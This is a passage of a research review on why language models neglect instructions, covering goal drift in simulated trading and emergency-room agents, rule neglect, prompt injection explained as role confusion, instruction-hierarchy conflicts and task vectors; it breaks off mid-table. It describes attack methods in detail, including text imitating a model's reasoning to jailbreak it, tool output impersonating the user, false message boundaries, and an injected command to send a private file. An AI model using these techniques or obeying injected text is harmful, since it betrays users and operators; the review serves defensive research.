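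All four models drifted to some extent, and generally more after a longer first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, even without outside pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs with a temporary goal, though it occasionally failed to sell old ones. Agents usually drifted more by keeping old stocks than by buying the wrong ones.

A longer first phase puts more text between the instruction and the decision, but it also contains more examples of the agent pursuing profit. Arike and colleagues tried to separate these effects. To test distance, they replaced the whole first phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift fell sharply on nearly every measure. To test exposure, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift then rose with the number of random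 replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original task tended to be the most susceptible.

The result favours exposure over distance, but Arike and colleagues call it only suggestive because most of the correlations with the original results were not statistically significant. The random replies were also not examples of seeking profit, so an agent that copied them would get a high drift score because it made no trades. The test therefore shows that a bad record can disrupt an agent, which fits the interference view, but not that the agent picks up another goal from the record.

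At the end of each run with a temporary goal, Arike and colleagues asked the agent to state the goal it was "generally following". If the third view is right, a drifting agent should still state the original goal, but the stated goals drifted along with the actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini usually did when it was also under pressure. For these older models, the results count against the third view.

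The agents' answers would be stronger evidence if the question had been about their instructions. An agent that accurately describes its recent behaviour will state a drifted goal even if it can still repeat the original. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something like this in one run. It described both phases correctly, including the switch to low emissions, and then said it was now choosing stocks purely for growth. In another run, stating the goal led GPT-4o to notice high-emission stocks that it should have sold.

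### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading task with newer models, all from 2025 or earlier. They measured drift from the money invested at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) / total money

If three quarters of the money is in the right stocks and the rest is in the wrong ones, drift is 0.25. Drift can return to zero if the agent corrects its portfolio, unlike the older action score, which accumulates over a run.

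When the goal was profit and the models were pressured through messages to favor lower emissions, every newer model stayed close to zero drift for 30 steps. Only GPT-4o mini, which Menon and colleagues included for comparison, drifted. They then had each newer model continue a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, for 10 more steps. The system prompt still set profit as the only goal, but the record now showed an agent buying low-emission stocks.

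Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash took on the drift and generally made it worse. In one run, Qwen described a low-emission stock as central to the fund's commitment to sustainability, though its instructions mention no such commitment. This looks more like a change in what the model took its goal to be than neglect of a goal it still recognised. The versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified profit as the goal but still struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to zero drift.

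The temporary-goal version provides better evidence for the third view. The agent had to minimise emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then switch to profit. Most newer models recognised the switch, but Qwen and both versions of Claude still drifted noticeably afterwards. More models drifted when they took over from GPT-4o mini ten steps after the switch, and the drift was worse after the longer first phase. When that phase lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within its ten steps. The others generally named the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but did not sell the low-emission stocks they already held.

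In one transcript, Qwen correctly wrote that profit was now its only objective and named two poor performers as "prime candidates for sale". In the same reply, it decided not to sell them because it had no explicit order to do so, although the system prompt required it to reallocate old investments as well as new money. Still, that reason misreads the instruction, so Qwen had the general goal right but not what the goal required it to do. The transcripts show that models can name the right goal and then fail to pursue it, but Menon and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

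In another test, each model built its own record by pursuing profit for 15 steps. Menon and colleagues then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the switch or changing the rest of the conversation. Qwen and the standard version of Claude consistently kept seeking profit. In one example, Claude kept ranking stocks by growth and did not mention the new goal, so it may never have registered the change. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched, and in one run wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate".

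Menon and colleagues then tested whether resistance to drift comes from obeying the instruction hierarchy. They set profit as the goal in the system prompt and had the user ask for low emissions immediately afterwards, with no earlier record for the model to imitate.

| Model | After taking over GPT-4o mini's drifting run | After its own goal changed | System goal against user's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
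| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the goal | Switched | Always followed the system |
| GPT-5-mini | Returned to the goal | Switched | Always followed the system |
| Qwen3-235B | Took on the drift | Did not switch | Next best after the GPT models |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Took on the drift | Switched | Mostly followed the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Named the goal but pursued it poorly | Switched | Mostly followed the user |
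| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Drifted somewhat | Did not switch | Mostly followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Named the goal but pursued it poorly | Usually switched | Better than without reasoning |

The two GPT models did well throughout, but among the other models, obeying the instruction hierarchy was a poor predictor of adopting a new goal. Qwen respected the system prompt more than Gemini did, yet it was worse at adopting a new goal. Gemini followed the user over the system prompt but readily broke with its own past actions when the system prompt changed. Seven model versions from four companies are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but the results suggest that ranking two explicit instructions correctly is a different skill from breaking with a pattern of past actions.

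Drift also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed them toward treating the sickest first. Menon and colleagues scored drift as the share of possible ordering mistakes the agent made. If two insured and two uninsured patients are waiting, the agent could order four pairs wrongly, so one wrong pair gives a score of 0.25.

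Most newer models resisted the pressure over 45 steps, although Gemini without reasoning and Claude with reasoning drifted. When models took over from a drifting GPT-4o mini, only Qwen kept notable drift. In the version with a temporary goal, only Qwen and Gemini without reasoning failed to recover fully. Menon and colleagues think the simpler choices made recovery easier. Past mistakes may also matter less here, because patients leave the queue, whereas an unwanted stock stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it. The models might also have had their own preferences about whom to treat first, which would make the two tasks harder to compare.

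### Missed rules without contrary examples

On the interference view, a model fails to follow an instruction because earlier replies compete with it. If the model also fails when nothing in the prompt contradicts the instruction, there must be another cause. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) tested this in single replies. The idea comes from research on prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home.

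Mittal took 90 requests that each combined a writing task with a formatting rule, then added a second task, such as a trivia question or an article to summarise. Programs checked the formatting. The three models followed 86 to 89 percent of the rules without the second task, and 67 to 72 percent with five maths problems added. The table gives the change in percentage points for some of the rules after Mittal added one maths problem.

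| Rule | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with a given phrase | −17 | −50 | −17 |
| Use an exact number of bullet points | −12 | −44 | −11 |
| Write only in capital letters | −17 | −17 | −22 |
| Use no commas | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| Avoid certain words | 0 | 0 | +6 |

On average, compliance suffered most for the rule that applied at the end of the reply. Mittal suggests that a ban on commas applies at every word, whereas the model has to add a closing phrase after writing hundreds of words about something else. There were only six requests for each rule, so the individual figures are rough.

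Many of the failures may come from ambiguity about how much of the reply the rule covers. In one request, o4-mini had to write a rap song, finish it with "Peace!" and add nothing after that, and also summarise a news article. It ended the song correctly and put the summary underneath. The checking program counted this as a failure, but plenty of people would have answered the same way. Mittal examined 187 failures in which the model had completed the added task correctly, and classified 169 of them as cases where the model had applied the rule in one part of the reply but not throughout. In those cases, the model could have remembered the rule but treated it as covering only the first task.

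Compliance rose to between 90 and 100 percent when Mittal labelled the rule as important and added a reminder at the end. The more prominent wording may have helped, but the experiment cannot show how much, because this version also left out the original writing task. That gave the model less to do and made it clearer where the rule applied. Some failures remained. For example, Llama was told to write only in capitals but wrote "Binnacle" instead of "BINNACLE" in the middle of an otherwise capitalised answer to a question about ships.

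A general reminder helped much less when there were several rules, adding 2 to 6 points on average. With five rules and three maths problems, o4-mini followed all the rules only 33 percent of the time. This resembles Duncan and colleagues' finding that people neglect rules more when they have more of them to follow. But some decline is inevitable, because a model that follows each rule 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, will follow all five only 59 percent of the time.

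A simpler rule leaves less room for misunderstanding. For *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, Damon McMillan ran 1,650 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A project instruction file required the agent to start every function (a named block of code) with a certain comment, which it never wrote without the file. When the file was present, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied for roughly 60 to 68 percent of functions in the main comparisons.

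McMillan varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule, the number of instruction files and whether another file contradicted the rule. None of these had a detectable effect. The evidence for no effect is stronger for length and contradiction; position and number of files could still make a difference of up to about six points. Like the trading experiment, these results suggest that distance from an instruction matters less than one might expect, at least for files of this size.

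What the agent had already written in the session mattered more. The odds of including the comment fell by about 5.6 percent with each new function. Odds that start at 2 to 1, a 67 percent chance, would fall to about 1.1 to 1, or 53 percent, after ten more functions. McMillan found this pattern while analysing the data, not in a planned test, and it varied a lot between tasks. In one task the odds did not decline steadily, while in another they fell by 17 percent per function.

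Even in the second task, compliance with the rule did not fall for every kind of file. For components, which are reusable pieces of a web page, it fell from 98 percent early in the session to 14 percent late in the session, but it stayed high for files that define whole pages and layouts. General forgetting would not obviously produce this difference. The agent might have copied its own omissions from similar files, or come to treat the rule as irrelevant to components.

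In 112 of the main set's 1,150 sessions with an instruction file, the agent explicitly acknowledged the rule. It then followed the rule in 72 percent of functions, compared with 63 percent in the other sessions. So even after acknowledging a rule that takes almost no skill to follow, the agent broke it in more than a quarter of functions. This is probably the clearest evidence for the third view in an ordinary task, although the agent may have acknowledged the rule long before breaking it.

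### What a correct statement shows

A model that misunderstands an unclear instruction can seem to neglect it, and Menon and colleagues tested for this. Their prompt, taken from the earlier trading experiment, did not say explicitly that the whole budget included existing investments. They added a sentence saying so and repeated the test in which models continued GPT-4o mini's run. Under the old prompt, GPT-5-mini had often expressed the right goal but failed to follow it fully. With the extra sentence, it consistently reached zero drift, so its apparent neglect was mostly a misunderstanding of the task. The other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini without reasoning got marginally worse, so this ambiguity was not their main problem.

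A correct answer about an instruction is also weaker evidence from a language model than from a person. Duncan's participants had to retrieve the rules from memory, whereas a model usually has the instruction in its prompt and can copy the relevant sentence. Kruthof accepts this, and says that the questions test whether the model can still read and report the constraints when asked, not whether the constraints influence the proposal. A model could correctly report that it was told to "answer in Russian" and still not use that instruction when answering a question about the museum.

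A similar gap appears in robots. *RoboFollow* (2026) reports tests in which a robot's vision and language model answered questions about a task. Even when the answers were correct, the robot made the wrong movement in about half of the attempts. The model's ability to describe the scene did not ensure that the part of the system that generates actions would use that information.

A statement that the model makes just before it acts, without being asked, is more convincing. Examples are Qwen's remarks about which stocks to sell and Hermes reasoning its way to "USA" and then answering "EU". But a written goal or plan is only more text in the prompt, and the model may fail to act on that too. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still treats goal drift as unsolved, partly because a plan does not guarantee reliable execution and drift builds up through actions that each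 look plausible. It proposes training a second agent to watch for drift and correct it during the task.

Neglect and interference can also occur together. The third view places the failure between the goal a model can state and the action it takes, and a record full of contrary actions could cause that failure. Deleting the instruction would show whether it still has any influence. If a drifting trader makes the same trades without its system prompt, the goal was no longer affecting them, but if it drifts further, the goal was still having some effect. McMillan's sessions without an instruction file allow this kind of comparison. The agent never wrote the comment in those sessions, so the comments it still wrote late in sessions with the file show that the rule was having some effect, even though the agent was leaving many out.

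## Fourth view: the model mistakes who is speaking

A visitor asks a museum's chatbot to look up the opening hours, and the museum's website contains a line telling chatbots to reply in French. The line has no authority because it is tool output. According to the fourth view, the chatbot obeys the line because it mistakes it for a message from the visitor. This can happen even if the chatbot correctly gives the visitor's messages more authority than tool output.

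A single sentence can be enough to make the model mistake who is speaking, without a series of examples. If the model works out who is speaking partly from how a passage sounds, then rewording the passage should change whether the model obeys it, even if its label and meaning stay the same. This prediction does not obviously follow from the other views.

Obedience alone is poor evidence for this view. A model that follows a command on a web page may have mistaken the source, or it may have identified the source correctly and followed the command despite the source's low authority. The reply would be the same in both cases, so researchers have tried to tell them apart by examining the model's internal activity.

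### Role probes

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes to measure which role a model assigns to each token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's internal activity. Ordinary conversations would be bad training data for these probes because a user's message both has the user label and sounds like a user, so a probe could learn to detect either the label or the style.

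The researchers therefore took passages of ordinary web text and put each one under five labels: system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning, the last of which marks the text that some models write before they answer. The words were identical in all five versions, so a probe could only learn the effect of the label. For any token, the trained probe gives a probability for each of the five roles.

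Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels in place, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85 percent, compared with 3 percent for the user's messages and 5 percent for the assistant's replies. When the researchers removed all the labels, the model's reasoning still scored 83 percent. When they labelled the whole conversation as the user's, it scored 85 percent as reasoning and only 2 percent as user text.

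The probes had learned from labels alone, yet they responded to style. Ye and colleagues infer that the model represents "labelled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" as the same thing. A more cautious interpretation is that the two have overlapping effects on the part of the model's activity that the probe measures.

The website case needs a different comparison, in which users' words carry a tool label. Ye and colleagues relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. In four models, those messages still scored 76 to 88 percent as user text and at most 20 percent as tool text.

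The probes also scored tokens lower as system text the further they were from the start of the prompt, and inserting extra system labels made no difference. Ye and colleagues suggest that this decline is why long system prompts lose some of their effect.

### From confusion to obedience

To test whether these readings matter for behaviour, Ye and colleagues tried attacks in which a user's message or a web page contained text that imitated the model's own reasoning. A model normally acts on its reasoning without questioning it, so text it mistakes for its reasoning should influence it unusually strongly. When given 313 harmful requests, either plain or with standard jailbreaks, six OpenAI models complied at most 4 percent of the time. With the imitation added, they complied about 60 percent of the time on average, and the GPT-5 models complied between 17 and 52 percent of the time.

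Absurd justifications worked nearly as well as plausible ones, at 60 and 63 percent, so the argument was not what made them work. Style mattered far more. When the researchers had another model reword the imitations to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style, success fell from 61 to 10 percent. Rewording also lowered the imitations' score as reasoning on the probe from 79 to 29 percent. The original imitations scored higher than the model's real reasoning, which scored 68 percent.

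A more ordinary kind of prompt injection gave a similar result. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file to a stranger. Ye and colleagues kept the command the same and varied the text around it, which changed how strongly the model represented the command as the user's. They measured this with probes before the model wrote anything, and grouped 1,000 trials by the measurement. The agent sent the file in 2 percent of trials in the lowest group and 70 percent in the highest, and the rate rose almost steadily in between.

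The surrounding text sometimes stated whom the command came from. The probe reading still predicted success among trials with the same stated source, so it was more informative than the statement alone. This suggests the reading was not just a side effect of the statement's influence on the agents.

### Role spoofing

Ye and colleagues describe two ways a model could resist an injection. It could recognise that a command came from a web page and disregard it for that reason, or it could recognise the command as a familiar type of attack. Only the first method should work against an unfamiliar attack. They argue that current models rely mainly on recognising attacks.

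Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested this on newer models in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. Role spoofing is their term for an attack in which untrusted text impersonates the user. They used AgentDojo, a collection of simulated workplace tasks in which an attacker wants the agent to do something the user did not ask for. A model may refuse some of the attacker's tasks no matter who asks, so they also measured how often it carried out the same tasks when the real user requested them.

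| Model | Followed when the user asked | Followed when tool output impersonated the user | Second rate as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

Claude Opus 5 has a low rate in the middle column only because it also refused most of these tasks when the user asked. The impersonator influenced it about as much as the user did, as we would expect if the model had mistaken who was speaking.

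In a second test, Edelman and colleagues drew the attacker's tasks and the user's from the same pool of everyday jobs, such as forwarding an email. Nothing about the attacker's task looked malicious, so a model could resist only by keeping track of who had asked. The attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5 percent. The test favored the attacker, who could insert any text into a tool's output, whereas real applications can filter that text first.

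These mistakes are odd because the correct method is simple. Special markers, which ordinary text cannot contain, separate the messages in a prompt, and the role comes straight after each marker, so a model only has to look back to the last real marker to tell who is speaking. Edelman and colleagues think models learn other methods because those work equally well on normal training data. A model can judge by content, since short requests usually come from users and blocks of data from tools. It can also judge by structure, treating anything that looks like a message boundary as one, whether or not the marker is real.

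They separated the effects of misleading content and false boundaries by asking models whether a given snippet came from a tool. Some conversations had only misleading content, and others had false boundaries around random web text. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong when the content was misleading but failed when the boundaries were false, while misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than false boundaries did. So style is not the only cue, though the experiments by Ye and colleagues might suggest it is, and the mix of cues differs from model to model.

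Training a model against one kind of attack may just make it rely on the other cue. Edelman and colleagues trained a very small model on artificial conversations, and at first it judged roles by content. After further training on attacks with misleading content, it resisted those attacks but began to trust false boundaries. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, which both kinds of attack had fooled completely. Training on false boundaries did not protect it from misleading content. Training on misleading content raised its accuracy to at most 36 percent on a few kinds of false boundary, and did not help with false boundaries in Qwen's own format.

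As a defence, Edelman and colleagues use probes to compare the source a model internally assigns to each passage with the true source, which is always available to the software running the model. If the model internally attributes part of a web page to the user, the software can raise an alarm. Unlike Ye and colleagues, they trained their probes on whole conversations made of random tokens. These probes separated successful attacks from clean conversations almost perfectly, and did better than probes trained on real injections. Asking the model who wrote a passage also worked at first, but an attacker could defeat this check by including an instruction about how to answer. The probes cannot catch an injection that the model obeys while correctly attributing it to a tool.

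### Conflicts without an impostor

Models also break the instruction hierarchy without any impersonation. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave six models conflicting system and user instructions, such as to answer in English and to answer in French. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. The six models followed a single instruction 75 to 91 percent of the time, but when two conflicted, they followed the system instruction only 10 to 46 percent of the time on average.

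Geng and colleagues then put both instructions in the user's message and attributed them to people of different standing. Among replies that followed exactly one instruction, three models followed the one with majority support 62 to 78 percent of the time. The same models had followed the system's instruction over the user's only 14 to 48 percent of the time. Geng and colleagues conclude that social cues from pretraining influence models more than role labels do.

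A model that ignored the social cues would score about 50 percent, since each instruction had the higher standing equally often. Majority support therefore had a real but moderate effect. An instruction from a chief executive beat one from an intern only 54 percent of the time in Qwen and 32 percent in Claude, so neither model showed much deference to authority. The system prompt's score of 14 percent is far below 50, which means that something about the arrangement strongly favoured the user, perhaps that the user's message came last.

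*Position, Role or Label* separately varies a source's position, role label and description, which usually change together. The study covers 14 models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, most with written reasoning both on and off, for a total of 26 configurations. The first of two conflicting lines won 72 to 95 percent of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23 to 63 percent of the time when they were in separate messages.

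The operator's line came first, in the system message. When later lines conflicted with it, Qwen 3 followed it 6 to 17 percent of the time and Qwen 3.5 did so 12 to 42 percent of the time. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to follow the hierarchy, followed it 63 and 76 percent of the time. If Qwen also represents early text as system text, as the probes of Ye and colleagues would suggest, then it probably identified the line's source correctly and still followed the later line.

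To isolate the effect of the role label, the researchers compared the operator's line in its real role with the same words in a user message that described them as the operator's policy. When the line came last, gpt-oss followed it about 88 percent of the time in its real role and 54 to 63 percent of the time in the user message. A real label can therefore have an effect that a description in the text does not. But when the line came first and the task was to call a tool or write a file, every configuration followed it less often in the real system role than in the user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. This drop may have little to do with authority, since the system message also contains the tool descriptions, right beside the operator's line, and the drop did not appear in tasks without tools.

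*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found equally large differences among eight models tested on 41 pairs of conflicting instructions. Every model followed the instructions at least 94 percent of the time when there was no conflict. Compared with putting both instructions in the user's message, moving one to the system prompt made Gemma-4-31B 45 points more likely to follow it and Llama-3.1-8B 29 points less likely. A model that could not tell the roles apart should have shown no difference, so Llama was apparently sensitive to the role label but responded to it in the wrong direction.

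### Results from the laboratories

The companies' own tests show rapid progress against prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79 percent of indirect attacks, up from 96.23 percent, and 99.99 percent of users' attempts to override the system's or developer's instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the earlier results, for GPT-5.6 Sol, as failure rates of about 0.05 percent on direct attacks and 3.77 percent on indirect ones.

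Indirect attacks thus succeeded about once in 480 attempts, down from about once in 27. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI built, and OpenAI also used this approach to train Astra. A high score could mean that Astra tracks sources better, or that it recognises the kinds of attack GPT-Red produces very well. The fine-tuning results from Edelman and colleagues are a reason to test Astra with unrelated attacks, but their experiments did not include Astra.

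Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems by attacking them.

Success rates for single attempts can understate the risk from a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 worked would be 34 percent. Real attempts are not independent. In older figures for Claude Opus 4.6 reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. At that rate, at least one of 20 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 percent, probably because no attempt worked in some situations. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 percent. In a restricted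 coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. A success rate for prompt injection is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards.

### Does the confusion cause the obedience?

A probe can detect information that the model does not use. Text that sounds like the user might make the model obey through some other mechanism and separately raise the probe's reading. The rewording experiment by Ye and colleagues does not rule this out, because removing a passage's style could make it less effective for several reasons at once.

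In Llama-3.1-8B, Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that accuracy in predicting an outcome was a bad guide to what controlled it. A probe of the model's activity just before the reply predicted with 97 percent accuracy whether the model would follow the system or the user. Predictions based only on which instructions were in conflict and how they were worded were 80 percent accurate. They then tried to change the outcome in four of the conflicts by adding a direction to the model's activity. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised the rate of following the system only from 13 to 16 percent, while an average of four other directions, one from each conflict, raised it to 53 percent.

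In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in how models represent roles. Their probes had to distinguish a command that the user wanted the model to carry out from the same command given as text to summarise. In the hardest version, quotation marks appeared with one role in the training data and with the other in the test data. The probes scored 0.92 for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

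Yu and colleagues then ran Qwen on two requests, one needing a weather tool and one a calculator, and swapped only the part of the activity along the role direction. In layers 8 to 16 the swap never changed the model's choice of tool, although probes could already read the role before the swap took effect. In layers 18 to 22 it changed the choice 82 to 98 percent of the time. But both requests were genuine instructions from the user, so in the later layers this direction seems to carry information about tool choice as well as roles.

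Yu and colleagues tested the fourth view more directly by reducing the activity along the role direction in layer 24 whenever it was higher than in harmless prompts. The success rate of attacks on Qwen fell from 46 to 26 percent, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks. So the representation of roles probably contributes to obedience, at least in this small model, but more than half of the successful attacks still worked. In separate tests, directions that worked against injections from one kind of source worked poorly against others. A model may have a general signal for "this is an instruction" without having a single place where a change would stop every injection.

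### Examples with the correct label

The fourth view has the most trouble explaining the fifty French replies. They have the assistant label, they sound like an assistant, and in an ordinary conversation the model wrote them, so there is no mistake about who is speaking. A model that identified the speaker correctly should give these replies no authority, yet such replies often override an instruction.

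In Camassa and Shiller's experiment the replies were pre-written, so the models could have mistaken them for their own. But warning models of this in advance made no reliable difference on average. Goal drift is also a problem for this view, because a drifting agent is often following a record of its own actions. In the trading simulation, how well a model obeyed the hierarchy poorly predicted whether it could break with that record.

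Ye and colleagues say that the assistant label marks text for a model to trust and continue from, and that past assistant messages set the model's future persona. If so, French replies influence the model because it correctly identifies their source. Mistaking the speaker would matter when an attacker pastes a made-up conversation into a single user message, because the model might treat the invented replies as its own. This is compatible with Anil and colleagues' finding that changing the role labels did little to slow a many-shot jailbreak.

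Role probes could test this idea directly. An experimenter could give a model the same fifty French replies as real assistant turns, as a transcript in the user's message and as text on a web page, then measure how strongly the model represents them as the assistant's and how often they override its instructions. If override rises with the strength of that representation, regardless of how the replies are labelled, the model's idea of who is speaking helps determine how much the examples count. If the replies are equally effective wherever they appear and whatever the probes measure, the model's idea of who is speaking does not affect how much they count.

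## Do instructions and examples create the same internal task?

The instruction "answer in Russian" must change the museum chatbot's internal activity in a way that makes a Russian reply more likely. Fifty French replies must also affect that activity. Researchers have compared how models represent a task given by an instruction and one given by examples, mostly using small models and simple tasks such as naming a country's capital.

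Whether instructions and examples create the same internal task matters for explaining why examples can override instructions. If both feed one shared representation of the task, the French replies should gradually replace Russian with French in that representation, which fits the evidence view. If they create separate representations, the model could answer in French while the Russian instruction stayed intact, which fits interference or goal neglect. Neither conclusion necessarily follows, because a model could keep the two representations separate at first and combine them into a single belief later, and copying could still distort a shared representation.

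### How to extract a task from a model

Hendel, Geva and Globerson, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), gave models prompts with several examples of a task. They recorded the activity in a middle layer at the last token before the answer, and called this recording a task vector. They then gave the model a new question with no examples and replaced its activity at the same place with the task vector. The model performed the task from the first prompt, although nothing in the second prompt specified it.

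Todd and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024), traced this kind of information to particular attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, restate the method. For the task of naming capitals, it works as follows:

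1. Collect prompts with ten examples that the model answers correctly. For each head, average its output at the final token of these prompts.
2. Scramble the examples, so that Japan goes with Santiago and Chile with Paris. The prompt keeps its format but no longer shows the task.
3. Run the model on a scrambled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much likelier the right answer becomes. Do the same for every head.
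4. Take the heads with the highest scores, typically 20, and add up their averages. The sum is the function vector.

The score in step 3 is a difference between two probabilities:

score of a head = P(right answer, with that head's output replaced) − P(right answer, without the replacement)

Suppose the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 5 percent on a scrambled prompt about Egypt, and replacing one head's output raises it to 12 percent. That head scores 0.07 on that prompt. To test the finished vector, researchers add it to the model's activity about a third of the way through the layers and check whether the model answers "Cairo" to a bare question about Egypt.

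### Vectors from instructions

Davidson and colleagues adapted the method to instructions. They had a large model write instructions for about 50 tasks and kept the five that worked best for each task. An instruction has no labels to scramble, so in step 2 they replaced it with text that didn't describe the task: random tokens about as probable as the instruction, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks. They mainly tested Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights, using the pretrained and assistant versions of each.

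In the best models, the vectors from instructions raised accuracy on bare questions from below 20 percent to above 50 percent. They helped much less when the prompt contained ten scrambled examples, a setting where vectors from examples did well. This is at most weak evidence that bad examples can override an instruction, because Davidson and colleagues had chosen the example heads for exactly that setting, and scrambled examples don't demonstrate a rival task.

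The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples were mostly different, with 7 in common in the 3B models and 4 in the 8B models. That overlap is still far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average. In the shared heads, instructions and examples produced more similar activity in later layers than in earlier ones. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two forms of prompt use different but partly overlapping mechanisms.

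The overlap was also lopsided. Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors by choosing heads with one form of prompt and measuring their activity with the other. Vectors built from examples were generally still usable when the heads had been chosen with instructions, but vectors built from instructions were worse when the heads had been chosen with examples. The heads that matter most for instructions therefore seem to play a small part in learning from examples, while the heads that matter most for examples seem to contribute less to following instructions. Scores for instruction heads were lower, which suggests that models spread the processing of instructions over more heads.

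Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone, as we would expect if they held different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from a stronger intervention. The two vectors always specified the same task, so the experiment can't show what happens when they specify different tasks.

Instruction vectors depended heavily on training. In OLMo 2, whose developers released a version from each training stage, vectors from examples worked even in the pretrained model. Vectors from instructions improved after fine-tuning on ideal replies and again after training on people's preferences, but hardly at all after the last stage of reinforcement learning. This resembles the pattern Camassa and Shiller saw in the behaviour of a newer OLMo model. Perhaps preference training strengthens the internal signal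 from an instruction, though nobody has measured both the signal and the behaviour in the same model.

### Switching off one kind of task learning

The lists of heads for instructions and examples can differ even if each kind of prompt could work with the other's heads. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, tested this more directly by switching heads off. They multiplied the output of every head in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and trained the gates to ruin performance with one kind of prompt while preserving it with the other. They trained the gates on five tasks at a time and tested them on a sixth.

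When they trained the gates to block learning from examples, accuracy with ten examples fell to zero on the sixth task. Accuracy with an instruction held up well on three of the six tasks. In the opposite direction, blocking instructions left learning from examples largely intact on four of the six. Turning singular nouns into plurals shows how uneven the separation was:

| What the gates blocked | Accuracy with an instruction | Accuracy with ten examples |
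|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 98% |
| Instructions | 0% | 92% |
| Learning from examples | 21% | 0% |

These results support at least partly separate mechanisms, and they come from interventions, not just from comparing lists. However, the "instruction" prompts also contained a single example, so the model may not have relied on the instruction alone. In tests on grammar, common sense and mathematics, 84 percent of heads helped or hindered in at least one run of the method, but far fewer did so in every run. A model can apparently do the same job with several combinations of heads, so neither method gives a definitive list.

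### Different tasks or different formats?

An instruction and a set of examples may produce different vectors just because they look different on the page. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared the vectors produced when the same task was presented through English examples, French or Spanish examples, and multiple-choice questions. They used seven tasks, such as finding a word's opposite, and four models with up to 72 billion weights.

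Function vectors for the same task were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended examples and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same format had an average similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. By this measure, two sets of examples of one task can look like different tasks when their formats differ. Differences in format could therefore explain part of the gap that Davidson and colleagues found between instructions and examples.

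Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose activity was similar for the same task in any format. They found some and called the sum of their outputs a concept vector. These heads were in roughly the same layers as the heads that make up function vectors, but almost none belonged to both groups.

They compared the two kinds of vector using prompts with conflicting examples. Each prompt had three examples of one task followed by two of English-to-French translation. Without an added vector, the model tended to continue translating, so the researchers added each vector to try to push it back to the first task. In one prompt, the first task was giving opposites and the last word was "salty". The model initially gave a probability of 49 percent to the start of the French word for "salty" and 2 percent to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points,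 when the researchers added each vector.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
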